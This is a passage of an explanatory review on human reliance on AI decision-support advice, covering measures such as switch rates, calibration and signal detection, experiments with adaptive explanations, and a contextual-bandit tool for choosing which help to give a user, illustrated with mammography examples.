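# Adaptive explanations, confidence ratings and second human review in AI decision support

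## How people use AI advice and how that use is measured

AI decision support is software that advises a human decision-maker. For example, it can advise a dermatologist on whether a skin lesion is malignant, or an endoscopist on what kind of growth a colonoscopy has found. The user is the person who receives the advice and makes the first human decision on a case. Leaving the decision to a person means that someone can answer for the result. The user and the AI together may also do better than either alone, since people and programs do not make all the same mistakes. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calls this complementary performance and cites many experiments that failed to find it, in which people with AI advice did worse than the AI alone.

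Users lose accuracy when they accept wrong advice or reject correct advice. Researchers have tried to reduce these losses by adapting the explanation to the user or the case, asking users for a judgement and a confidence rating before the decision is final, and sending some cases to a second person, especially when the AI's advice has changed the user's answer.

### One case, step by step

Suppose a radiologist is reading a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, for a screening programme and must decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. The radiologist studies the images unaided and records an initial judgement of "no recall", then adds a confidence rating, say a 70% chance of being right.

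After the radiologist makes an initial judgement of "no recall", the screen shows the AI's advice, which is "recall", along with an explanation consisting of an outline around a suspicious area and a score. The radiologist looks at that area again and makes the final decision. Staying with "no recall" rejects the advice. Changing to "recall" is a switch, a final decision that replaces the initial judgement with the AI's answer. The case may then go to a second reviewer, another radiologist who examines it with or without seeing the earlier answers.

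When the AI's advice appears, the form, content or presence of an adaptive explanation depends on the user, the case or the AI's confidence. A trainee might see a longer explanation than a senior colleague, or the outline might appear only when the AI's score is borderline. Radiologists are asked for a judgement and a confidence rating earlier, before they see any advice, and recording these answers makes later changes visible.

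Second review is the last step and needs a rule for selecting cases. A change trigger sends a case to a second reviewer when the user has switched to the AI's answer. A disagreement trigger does so when the user's and the AI's independent answers differ, whatever the user does next. A disagreement trigger needs only those two answers, so a clinic could use it without showing the radiologist the AI's advice.

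If users see the AI's advice from the start, as they might in many workplaces, there is no initial judgement, and nobody can tell later whether the advice changed their decision. Experimenters therefore usually ask for a judgement before showing the advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that users answered before seeing the advice in 20 of them.

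If a study didn't record users' initial judgements, researchers can still estimate how often the advice changed users' answers by using a control group that worked without AI. If 40% of unaided users disagree with the AI on a case, and only 30% of advised users do, then about a quarter of the users who would have disagreed switched to the AI's answer. This estimate doesn't identify which individuals switched.

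### Reliance, switching and calibration

Overreliance means following wrong AI advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct AI advice. Both are easiest to observe when the user and the AI start from different answers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance cannot be inferred when the answers already match. For example, if a radiologist had decided on "recall" before the software advised it, the final decision would be the same whether the radiologist relied on the software or ignored it.

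When a question has two possible answers and the user and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the AI is right, switching to its answer corrects the user's mistake, and not switching is underreliance. If the AI is wrong, switching is overreliance, and not switching preserves a correct answer.

The switch rate is how often users change their answer to match the AI's. Some studies divide the number of switches by all decisions. Guo and colleagues divide by only the decisions where the user and the AI initially differ, which gives a higher rate for the same behaviour. Neither version distinguishes good switches from bad ones.

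Definitions of overreliance also vary. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used a broad definition that counts any wrong final answer matching wrong advice as overreliance, even if the user had chosen that answer before seeing the advice. Another ten included only cases where the user's initial answer differed from the advice. The choice of definition can reverse a study's main finding, as the worked example below shows.

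Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. When a well-calibrated user gives many answers at 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct, and the same holds at every other confidence level. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 90 students answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Their mean confidence was 64%, but only 47% of their answers were correct. This gap probably exaggerates students' general overconfidence, because the researchers set out to write questions that people get wrong.

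Well-calibrated confidence ratings are not always useful. A radiologist who is right on 69% of cases and rates their confidence at 69% every time is perfectly calibrated, but these ratings cannot help find the mistakes because right and wrong answers get the same rating.

### Telling good advice from bad

A user may often switch to the AI's answer because they recognise good advice, or because they follow nearly all advice. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology for analysing yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, distinguishes between these two reasons. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to people who check AI outputs. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) built on that work to describe how people take advice.

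The calculation needs two shares, both taken from cases where the AI's answer opposes the user's initial judgement. H is the share of right opposing advice that the user follows. F is the share of wrong opposing advice that the user follows. Then:

d' = z(H) - z(F)

c = -(z(H) + z(F))/2

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. It is 0 when p is one half and negative when p is smaller.

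The formulas are based on two overlapping bell curves of equal width. One shows how convincing the user finds opposing advice when it is right, and the other when it is wrong. Right advice is more convincing on average. The distance between the peaks is d', which measures how well the user tells right advice from wrong. At a d' of 0, the user follows right and wrong advice equally often. The user accepts advice that is more convincing than some threshold, and c is the position of that threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A positive c means a general tendency to reject advice, and a negative c a tendency to accept it.

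### A thousand cases

The table applies these measures to 1,000 decisions, each with two possible answers. The figures are rounded from averages that Berger and colleagues estimated across ten datasets, none of them from mammography, so they describe a composite user rather than the users at any particular clinic. The figures are calculated as if users never change an answer the AI agrees with.

| Initial judgement and AI advice | Cases | Switches | Right at first | Right at the end |
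|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 560 | 0 | 560 | 560 |
| Both wrong | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI right, user wrong | 210 | 71 | 0 | 71 |
| AI wrong, user right | 130 | 26 | 130 | 104 |
| Total | 1,000 | 97 | 690 | 735 |

Before seeing any advice, the user is right in 560 + 130 = 690 cases, or 69%. The AI is right in 560 + 210 = 770 cases, or 77%. After the advice, the user is right in 560 + 71 + 104 = 735 cases, or 73.5%. The advice has raised the user's accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, while copying the AI every time would have raised it by 8.

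The user follows 71 of 210 pieces of correct opposing advice, so H is about 34%, and 26 of 130 pieces of wrong opposing advice, so F is 20%. The corresponding z values are about -0.41 and -0.84, which give a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. This user is weak at telling good advice from bad and has a marked tendency to reject both.

Of the 265 wrong final decisions, 139 came from users ignoring good advice, more than five times the 26 that came from users accepting bad advice. In the other 100, the user and the AI made the same mistake, so users could not have caught it by handling opposing advice better.

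That count gives every error equal weight, but in screening, a missed cancer is a different kind of harm from an unnecessary recall. Guo and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should measure losses by their consequences. In the example, the order would change only if accepting a piece of bad advice did over five times as much harm as ignoring a piece of good advice.

The definition of overreliance also changes the result for the same 1,000 cases. If only opposing advice is counted, the user follows wrong advice 20% of the time and rejects right advice 66% of the time, which looks like clear underreliance. Under the broad convention, the 100 shared mistakes also count as overreliance. The user ends up with the AI's wrong answer in 126 of the 230 cases where the AI is wrong, or 55%, and rejects right advice in only 139 of 770, or 18%. A reader who saw only the second pair of figures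 would probably conclude that the user trusts the AI too much.

Guo and colleagues avoid this by comparing the user with an ideal decision-maker. Someone who knows that the AI is right in 210 of the 340 disagreements, but cannot tell which ones, should follow it every time. Someone who can always recognise correct advice would follow it in just those 210 cases, or 62% of disagreements. The user in the table switches in 29%, which is too few by either standard.

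To add much to a more accurate AI, a user has to get better at telling when it is wrong, which means raising d' and not only lowering c. Suppose an explanation made all advice more persuasive, good and bad alike, so that c fell from 0.63 to 0 while d' stayed at 0.43. The user would accept about 58% of the right advice (H) and 42% of the wrong (F), and final accuracy would reach 75.9%. Lowering c further would raise accuracy to at most about 77.5%, barely better than the AI alone, with the user accepting 91% of the right advice and 82% of the wrong. If c instead stayed at 0.63 and d' rose to 1.5, accuracy would reach 79.4%.

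People do not always show a positive c. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants discussed questions for up to five minutes with an advisor. The advisor was often the language model GPT-5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer. On the last question, the advisor always opposed the participant's initial answer and was right about half the time. Participants switched to the model's answer in 78% of cases when it was right and in 63% when it was wrong.

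Those shares give a d' of about 0.44 and a c of about -0.55. The ability to tell good advice from bad is almost the same as in the table, but the tendency is reversed, toward accepting advice. With a fluent advisor that was wrong half the time, people lost more by accepting bad advice than by rejecting good advice. The d' is uncertain because it comes from 140 final questions and the difference between 78% and 63% fell just short of statistical significance.

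The symbols d' and c are also commonly used to describe performance on the task itself. For a radiologist, d' would measure how well they tell cancers from healthy tissue, and c how much evidence they require before a recall. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) used them this way with 290 people who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Accuracy and d' did not differ significantly between people with and without AI help. But c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower among those who received a recommendation, meaning that they answered "present" on weaker evidence. People who could explore the AI's evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same c as people with no AI. In screening, a similar shift would mean more unnecessary recalls and fewer missed cancers, with accuracy perhaps unchanged.

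### Trust questionnaires

Researchers often ask users how far they trust a system, which is easier than recording every initial judgement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that 57 measured trust and that 41 of those used mainly self-reports. But trust is an attitude, and it can differ from how much people act on a system's advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of it.

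People's answers to trust questionnaires correlate modestly with whether they follow AI advice. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* reports on 146 people who initially disagreed with the AI about how urgently a patient needed care. Scores on a trust scale written for AI health advice correlated with following the advice at 0.35. The correlation was 0.24 for an older survey of trust in automated systems and 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero, for a questionnaire on people's general readiness to trust.

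A questionnaire that perfectly predicted when people switch to the AI's advice would still not measure whether that advice was right. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an online experiment, dermatologists who trusted the system more were more likely to follow correct advice and less likely to reject wrong advice. A lower c (a greater willingness to accept advice) would produce this pattern, but higher trust scores alone would not show whether d' (the ability to tell right advice from wrong) had improved.

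Jones and colleagues found that ratings mostly changed in line with behaviour, but there were exceptions. In one experiment, participants learned after each of four rounds that their assistant had argued for the wrong answer. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 but still took its side on 61% of the final questions, which were the ones they had felt least sure about. In another experiment, which gave no feedback, participants correctly judged that an accurate assistant had made fewer errors than an inaccurate one, but they followed both about equally often.

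## Explanations that change with the case, the user's skill or the user's trust

Designers usually try to help people judge AI advice by attaching an explanation, such as a heatmap over an image, a list of the factors that counted most, or a paragraph arguing for the AI's answer. Most systems give every user the same kind of explanation on every case. In many experiments, this made users more willing to accept advice in general (a lower c) but hardly improved their ability to tell right advice from wrong (d'). Researchers have therefore tried explanations that adapt to the case, the user's skill or the user's trust.

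### What fixed explanations do

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. The language model GPT-5.1 advised them, and it judged 75% of the cars correctly. Every participant saw the model's overall verdict. Some also saw two separate verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the specifications. Some saw a short written explanation beside each verdict.

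| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 56.2% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate verdicts with explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% |

Explanations raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points when participants saw only the overall verdict, and by 3.8 points when they saw all three verdicts. Splitting the advice into parts added 1.4 points without explanations and 3.0 points with them, but the effect of splitting was not statistically significant.

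The gains came from people following the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Between the first and last rows of the table, the share of correct advice that people followed rose by 9.6 points, and the share of wrong advice they followed rose by 8.4. Because three-quarters of the advice was right, following more correct advice raised accuracy by 7.2 points, while following more wrong advice lowered it by 2.1. If half the advice had been wrong, the same changes in behaviour would have raised accuracy by less than one point.

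Participants saw the AI's advice from the start, so these shares include people who would have given the same answer without it. The shares give a d' of about 0.31 in the first row and 0.38 in the last, while c falls from about -0.31 to -0.56. The best group's accuracy was 66.9%, lower than if they had copied the AI on every car.

Participants also treated agreement between the two verdicts as a sign that the AI was right, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether its verdicts agreed or not. When the verdicts agreed, people who could see them rejected only 25.0% of the AI's wrong advice, compared with 37.5% for people who could not. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing them made almost no difference. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, which would be a simple adaptive explanation. By their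 figures, this would reduce false reassurance but would not help users catch more errors when the verdicts conflict.

Persuasive writing seems to have similar effects. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations from a large language model increased average reliance on the AI without meaningfully improving accuracy or calibration. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Fewer people outperformed the AI when they read persuasive explanations than when they saw a neutral explanation or the prediction alone.

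A fixed explanation can still help on some tasks. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with students on two kinds of problem. The first was a visual puzzle in which people choose the panel that completes a pattern. In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the AI's answer but rose after the explanation.

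In a second experiment, 100 students solved ten puzzles each, in five groups of 20. One group worked alone, and the other four saw AI answers that were right on six puzzles and wrong on four. Cohen and colleagues counted an error recovery whenever a student rejected a wrong AI answer and chose the correct one. Students who saw the AI's probability for each option did this 37.5% of the time (30 of 80), compared with 16.2% (about 13 of 80) for students who read a fluent written explanation.

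That contrast is striking but uncertain. Neither the difference in recovery across the four kinds of AI support (p = .055) nor the difference in overall accuracy was statistically significant. The two groups' advice also came from different AI models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations, while a network built for this type of puzzle supplied the probabilities, so something other than the format may explain the gap. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the paper's first version was titled "The Persuasion Paradox" and made a bolder claim about fluent explanations, which the researchers dropped in an August 2026 revision.

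Written explanations did best on the second kind of problem, logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Eighty students answered ten questions each, again with an AI that was right on six. Students given explanations from ChatGPT-5 got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer, 47.0% for those who saw probabilities and 55.5% for those given explanations by human experts. The ChatGPT-5 group was the only one to do better than the AI's own 60%. It also recovered from 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% for the group that saw only the answer.

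One possible reason is that readers can check a verbal argument against a verbal question, but have to translate a verbal account of a visual pattern back into shapes, which takes more effort. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five maze experiments with 731 people and argued that users weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefit, SmarterArticles reports. Cohen and colleagues caution that their two tasks differed in other ways. On the law school questions, for example, the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, which would have made the probability display less useful.

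### Who gains from an explanation

Averages can also hide opposite effects on different people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. The clinicians assessed 65 images unaided, 65 with the AI's estimate, and 65 with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the scan with parts of scans from the AI's training data, much as a clinician might say that a fetus looks like one they had previously seen at 30 weeks.

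The AI's estimates cut the clinicians' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3, but this further drop was not statistically significant. Some clinicians improved with explanations and others got worse. One clinician's agreement with the AI rose from 49% to 98% when explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97% to 69%.

Nicolson and colleagues looked for predictors of these differences, including age, clinical experience and earlier opinions of AI, but found none among the things they had recorded before the explanation round. Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to be those whose errors had fallen. Ten people are too few to rule out useful predictors, and some of the changes between rounds were probably due to chance.

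How much a user knows about the particular problem may matter more. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged whether eight AI answers, four of them correct, were right or wrong. Before seeing each answer, they said whether they knew the solution, might find it given time, or could not solve the problem.

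The researchers define false trust as the share of a user's accepted answers that are wrong. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so a user who accepted answers at random would have a false trust of about 50%.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Knew the solution | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 29.2% | 51.0% | 54.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 33.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% |
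| Arguments for and against | 28.6% | 35.7% | 45.9% |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 21.4% | 44.9% | 48.1% |
| Full text of the AI's reasoning | 33.3% | 41.3% | 43.9% |

Arguments for and against the AI's answer helped people who thought they might be able to solve the problem. Their accuracy at judging the AI was 64.0%, compared with 47.4% for similar people who saw only the answer. People who said they knew the solution were less accurate with the arguments than with the answer alone (61.5% against 80.0%). People who could not solve the problem did best with the full reasoning text, but only slightly better than with the arguments.

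If these differences are real, no single format would suit all three groups, and a system could use the familiarity rating to choose a format. But only 25 users saw each format, making eight judgements each, and dividing those 200 judgements by familiarity leaves some very small groups. The researchers do not report significance tests for the comparison and did not test a system that chose the format.

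Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures across all problems don't quite support this. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted 67.7% of right answers and 46.9% of wrong ones (d' about 0.54), while people who saw the full reasoning accepted 75.0% and 54.0% (d' about 0.57). Both d' values are well above the 0.16 for people who saw only the answer. The two formats differed mainly in c, which measures how ready people are to accept any answer. The full reasoning made people readier to accept, while the two-sided explanation left that tendency almost unchanged.

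### Adapting to the AI's confidence

An adaptive explanation needs an input that varies and a rule for choosing what to show based on that input. The AI's confidence is a convenient input because many systems already calculate it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues used it in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021). Their system showed users an explanation of the AI's top answer when the AI was confident, and explanations of its top two answers when it was not.

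In breast screening, a scan with a very high score would come with an outline of the suspicious area and the reasons for recall, while one with a borderline score would come with reasons for and against recall. The radiologist would see an argument against the AI's answer when that answer was least certain, without having to read two arguments on every scan.

According to Mishra and colleagues' summary, the study found that explanations made users more likely to accept both correct and incorrect advice. A rule that changes how many answers the system explains can still leave users with persuasive arguments for wrong answers.

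Other experiments suggest that the AI's confidence is useful information. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing users how confident the AI was made them more likely to follow correct advice and less likely to follow wrong advice. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate decisions in their puzzle experiment would have been if the AI's answer had been used whenever its top probability was well ahead of the next, and the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the students who saw those probabilities and made every decision themselves. The researchers tested this policy only on answers they had already collected, and it changes who decides rather than what the user sees. Still, the result suggests that students did not fully use the information in the probabilities.

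All of this depends on the AI being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. If it is confident and wrong, the user gets the one-sided explanation just when they most need a reason to doubt the answer. This could happen often with a model like the one that answered the law school questions, which frequently gave very high confidence to its wrong answers. A hospital would need to check the AI's calibration on its own patients before using such a rule.

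### Adapting to the user's trust

A system can also respond to how much the user trusts it at the time. It gives reasons to accept its advice when trust is low, because the user may dismiss good advice, and reasons to doubt it when trust is high, because the user may accept bad advice. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with members of the public who answered school science questions and with doctors who diagnosed patients from written descriptions.

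Each participant worked through 30 problems. On each one, they gave an initial judgement, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. That rating determined what they saw on the next problem:

- At 4 or below, the AI's advice came with three or four sentences supporting its answer.
- At 9 or 10, it came with one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong.
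- In between, participants saw only the answer and the AI's confidence.

Each version of the science experiment had 30 people per group, and each version of the medical experiment had 20 doctors per group. In most experiments, the advice came from a simulated AI, which let the researchers control how often it was right. It was right 71% of the time when its confidence was well calibrated, and 64% of the time in a version of the science task where it was overconfident.

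Before testing the rule, the researchers checked whether trust affected behaviour, using only cases where the user's initial judgement differed from the AI's answer. When the doctors' trust was high, they switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher.

When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13–31% across the three versions, and users' final accuracy improved by 10–19%. When trust was high, reasons for doubt reduced overreliance by 10–23%, and accuracy improved by 8–20%. The paper does not make clear whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes.

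In an experiment with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, 60 people answered science questions, and half of the participants saw explanations that adapted to their trust. When trust was low, people with adaptive explanations rejected 44.4% of the correct advice that opposed their initial judgement, compared with 65.1% in the other group. When trust was high, they accepted 42.4% of the wrong advice, compared with 56.4%. Accuracy on cases with either very low or very high trust was 67.8% with adaptive explanations and 58.4% without them.

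A general increase in following the AI explains these gains less well than those in the used-car experiment, because it would reduce underreliance but raise overreliance. Across the cases with very low or very high trust, the two rates added up to 68.2% in the adaptive group and 83.5% in the other. Some of this drop could come from making extreme users more moderate, without helping anyone recognise wrong advice. The drop looks too large for that to be the whole explanation, but it is a rough estimate because each group had 30 people.

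The results for doctors are valuable because 20 of the 22 reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers. The doctors also averaged 74% accuracy without help, slightly better than the AI's 71%, so copying the AI every time would have lowered their average.

The timing of the explanations also seemed to matter. Showing other groups a supporting explanation on every problem, whatever their trust, lowered the doctors' accuracy. Constant reasons for doubt helped less than reasons shown only when trust was high. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who constantly saw supporting explanations stopped believing them because many were misleading. People may also have paid less attention to reasons for doubt that appeared on every problem.

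Reasons for doubt may help partly by slowing people down. On the science questions, making people wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice before deciding also reduced overreliance when trust was high. Showing the message "AI is thinking" for 10 seconds before the advice when trust was low did not reduce underreliance.

The comparisons cover only moments when trust was very low or very high. An explanation may change a user's trust on later cases, so the people who reach those extremes could differ between groups. The researchers also pooled decisions from all users, so someone who often reported low trust had a large influence on the low-trust results. When they instead averaged person by person, the results varied widely, partly because some people had few such moments.

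The system also needs an estimate of how much the user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from how the interaction had gone, for example from how often the AI had recently been right. None of their five methods was reliable. The best estimates correlated with users' own ratings at about 0.51. No method scored above 0.5 on F1 for detecting moments of low or high trust. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed moments and false alarms. For now, users would have to rate their trust themselves, perhaps after every case.

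Participants also learned the right answer after each problem, which gave them a reason to revise their trust. A radiologist may not learn for months or years that a scan read as normal showed an early cancer, so their trust could change with little relation to the quality of the advice.

Giving users different reasons depending on how much they trust the system also raises an ethical concern, because a company could use the same method to manipulate them. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the system takes their trust into account.

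### Adapting to the AI's record on similar cases

A system's overall accuracy is of limited help in deciding a single case. An AI that is right 80% of the time may be right on 95% of routine cases and 60% of unusual ones. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people make better decisions when they can see the AI's accuracy on similar cases.

The task was to judge from census information whether a person in California earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees. It was right 80% of the time on people who were not in its training data.

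To find out where the AI tended to go wrong, the researchers trained another decision tree to predict whether the AI would classify a given person's income correctly. The tree used a series of questions about each person to sort similar people into groups. For each group, the researchers calculated the share of people the AI had classified correctly. If it had been right about 130 of the 200 people in a group, for example, the user would see an accuracy of 65% for similar individuals, next to the AI's overall accuracy of 80%.

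The experiment split 272 participants into five groups. One group worked without AI, and another saw only the AI's answer. The other three saw the answer plus one further figure, which was the AI's overall accuracy, its confidence in that answer, or its accuracy on similar people. Everyone did 10 practice cases and 40 paid ones, and learned after each decision whether they had been right. The AI was wrong on eight of the 40 paid cases. Its confidence and its accuracy on similar people were both below 80% on four of those mistakes, which gave users a useful warning, and above 80% on the other four, which gave them false reassurance.

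Behzad and colleagues found that the AI's confidence and its record on similar cases both helped people tell when to follow it, and that the record seemed slightly more helpful. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), a later article on the same study, adds that the record was especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong. Participants made better decisions but did not report understanding the AI better.

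The two articles conflict on whether telling people the AI's overall accuracy improves their decisions. In the first, any information about the AI's performance improved decisions, but in the second, information about overall accuracy did not. The case for local records does not depend on which result is right. However, both articles describe the same 272 people, so neither replicates the other.

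The record was a rough guide, and the tree that sorted people into groups predicted the AI's mistakes with only 66% accuracy. The tree was also trained on the same people as the AI. The AI was correct for 90% of those people, compared with 80% of new people, so its mistakes in training may not have been typical of those it would make later. A hospital could instead use the AI's mistakes on recent patients, but for rare conditions it might have too few similar cases for a reliable figure.

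Showing people the AI's past performance has not always helped. In *Engaging with AI*, a chart of this information slightly worsened people's ability to tell when to follow the AI, although the change was not statistically significant. People still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that the chart added complexity without helping people understand the AI. A single number for similar cases might be easier to use, but no experiment described here compares the two directly.

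Gurney and colleagues recommend local records for clinical decision support. Their study supports this only indirectly, because its participants were members of the public judging incomes. They also learned the correct answer immediately, so they could discover when the displayed record was useful.

### Can a system know which explanation a user needs?

Researchers have also tried to personalise explanations to lasting traits such as personality, but these traits may be poor predictors of which explanation will help. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, asked 149 people to review online comments that an AI had labelled toxic or harmless. The AI highlighted the ten words that had most influenced each label. The researchers recorded participants' age, gender, experience with AI and scores on five personality traits, then measured how participants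 used, understood and trusted the system.

Only age and openness to experience were related to how well people understood the AI, and none of the characteristics was related to engagement or trust. Nimmo and colleagues therefore question whether designers should pursue detailed personalisation. Their experiment weakens the case for using these characteristics to predict understanding or trust. But everyone saw the same kind of explanation, and people who understood it equally well could still benefit from different alternatives.

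Cristina Conati's research group found more promising results with students using an AI tutor that gives hints. In *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), explanations of the hints improved learning among students low in conscientiousness but not among those high in it. The explanations also made the hints less confusing for good readers but not for weaker ones. Students low in need for cognition, roughly the enjoyment of effortful thinking, gave the explanations less attention.

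The group then used these findings to design explanations for students who were likely to ignore explanations. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, found that the targeted students used the personalised explanations more, understood the hints better and learned more. This is direct evidence that adapting to a trait can work, but the researchers already knew which students tended to ignore explanations they could have learned from. They also aimed to improve learning, whereas a radiologist has to decide whether to accept advice on a scan. In that task, reading more explanations could make wrong advice more convincing.

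Skill at the task may be a better basis for adapting explanations than personality. Bahel and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations of an AI's suggestions in a decision game helped only less skilled players. Nicolson and colleagues report that Susanne Gaube and colleagues found a similar pattern with chest X-rays, where explanations helped doctors who were not specialists in the task but did not significantly improve the specialists' performance. Skill can also vary between cases. In the exam experiment, the same person might know the solution to one question and have no idea how to approach the next.

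Similarly, people's general readiness to trust poorly predicts whether they will follow AI advice. But in the experiments by Srinivasan and Thomason, people's latest rating of their trust in a particular AI was strongly related to whether they accepted its advice the next time it disagreed with them. A short question about the current case or system may therefore be more useful than a long personality questionnaire.

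Users could also choose explanations themselves, but they may not know which ones help. The ultrasound clinicians' opinions matched their results. In the exam experiment, however, Palod and colleagues report that people judged the AI's answers correctly 55.8% of the time when they found its full reasoning helpful, compared with 66.7% when they did not. People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they liked the reasoning, although only half of all the answers were right. A system that learned to show users the explanations they rated most highly could choose the ones that made wrong answers most convincing.

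## Learning from past decisions which help to give each user

A system could record whether each decision turned out to be right and use this to learn which help suits which user and case, instead of asking users which explanations they like. Designers would then not have to set the rule in advance. Srinivasan and Thomason did set it in advance, by choosing the trust ratings at which each kind of explanation appeared.

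Such a system starts with a description of the case, and perhaps of the user. It then picks a form of help, such as the AI's advice, an explanation without the advice, both, or nothing. After the user makes a decision, the system receives feedback on whether it was correct, which influences later picks. Researchers use the term "policy" for the rule that selects a form of help based on the description.

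The main difficulty is that each decision shows the result of only one form of help. If a radiologist misses a cancer after seeing the AI's advice, nobody learns whether they would have found it unaided. The system has to try each form of help on many similar cases before it can compare them, and users will make some avoidable mistakes during these trials.

### Learning while the user works

*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes Modiste, a tool that learns a separate policy for each user during use. It treats the choice of help as a contextual bandit problem, a name that comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts must spend some coins to find out which pays best. In a contextual bandit problem, the gambler also sees a description of the situation before each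 pull, and the best machine can change with the situation. In Modiste, the machines are the forms of help and the situation is the case.

For each case, Modiste does the following:

1. It turns the case into a list of numbers, chosen so that similar cases have similar numbers.
2. For each form of help, it estimates the chance that this user will get such a case wrong.
3. It picks the form with the lowest estimate, after subtracting a bonus from forms it has rarely tried on such cases.
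4. It records 1 if the user was wrong and 0 if the user was right, and updates the estimate for the form it used.

Modiste knows nothing about a new user at first, and learns about their strengths only from their mistakes.

One version of Modiste makes its estimates with LinUCB, a widely used bandit algorithm whose name is short for "linear upper confidence bound". It gives each form of help a score and picks the lowest:

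score(a) = θₐ·x − α√(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x)

Here a is a form of help, and x is the list of numbers describing the case, written as a column (xᵀ is the same list written as a row). θₐ is a list of weights, one for each number in x. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives θₐ·x, the estimated chance of a mistake with help a. Aₐ is a square table of numbers, or matrix, that records how often the system has used help a on each kind of case, and Aₐ⁻¹ is its inverse. The square root is large when the system has rarely used help a on similar cases. α sets how strongly the system favours help it has rarely tried.

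After the decision, the system updates its records for the form of help it used:

Aₐ ← Aₐ + xxᵀ

bₐ ← bₐ + ℓx

θₐ = Aₐ⁻¹bₐ

The outcome ℓ is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The list bₐ is the sum of the descriptions of the cases the user got wrong. It starts at zero, and Aₐ starts with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Suppose a system records only whether the breast tissue in a mammogram is dense, which makes tumours harder to see. Dense scans have x = (1, 0) and all others have x = (0, 1). The formulas then reduce to counting. If a radiologist has read n dense scans with help a and misread e of them, the estimated chance of a mistake is e/(n + 1) and the bonus is α/√(n + 1). The table uses α = 1, as Bhatt and colleagues did in their experiments with people.

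| Help on dense scans | Past scans | Mistakes | Estimated chance of a mistake | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.33 | -0.11 |
| AI advice | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | -0.25 |

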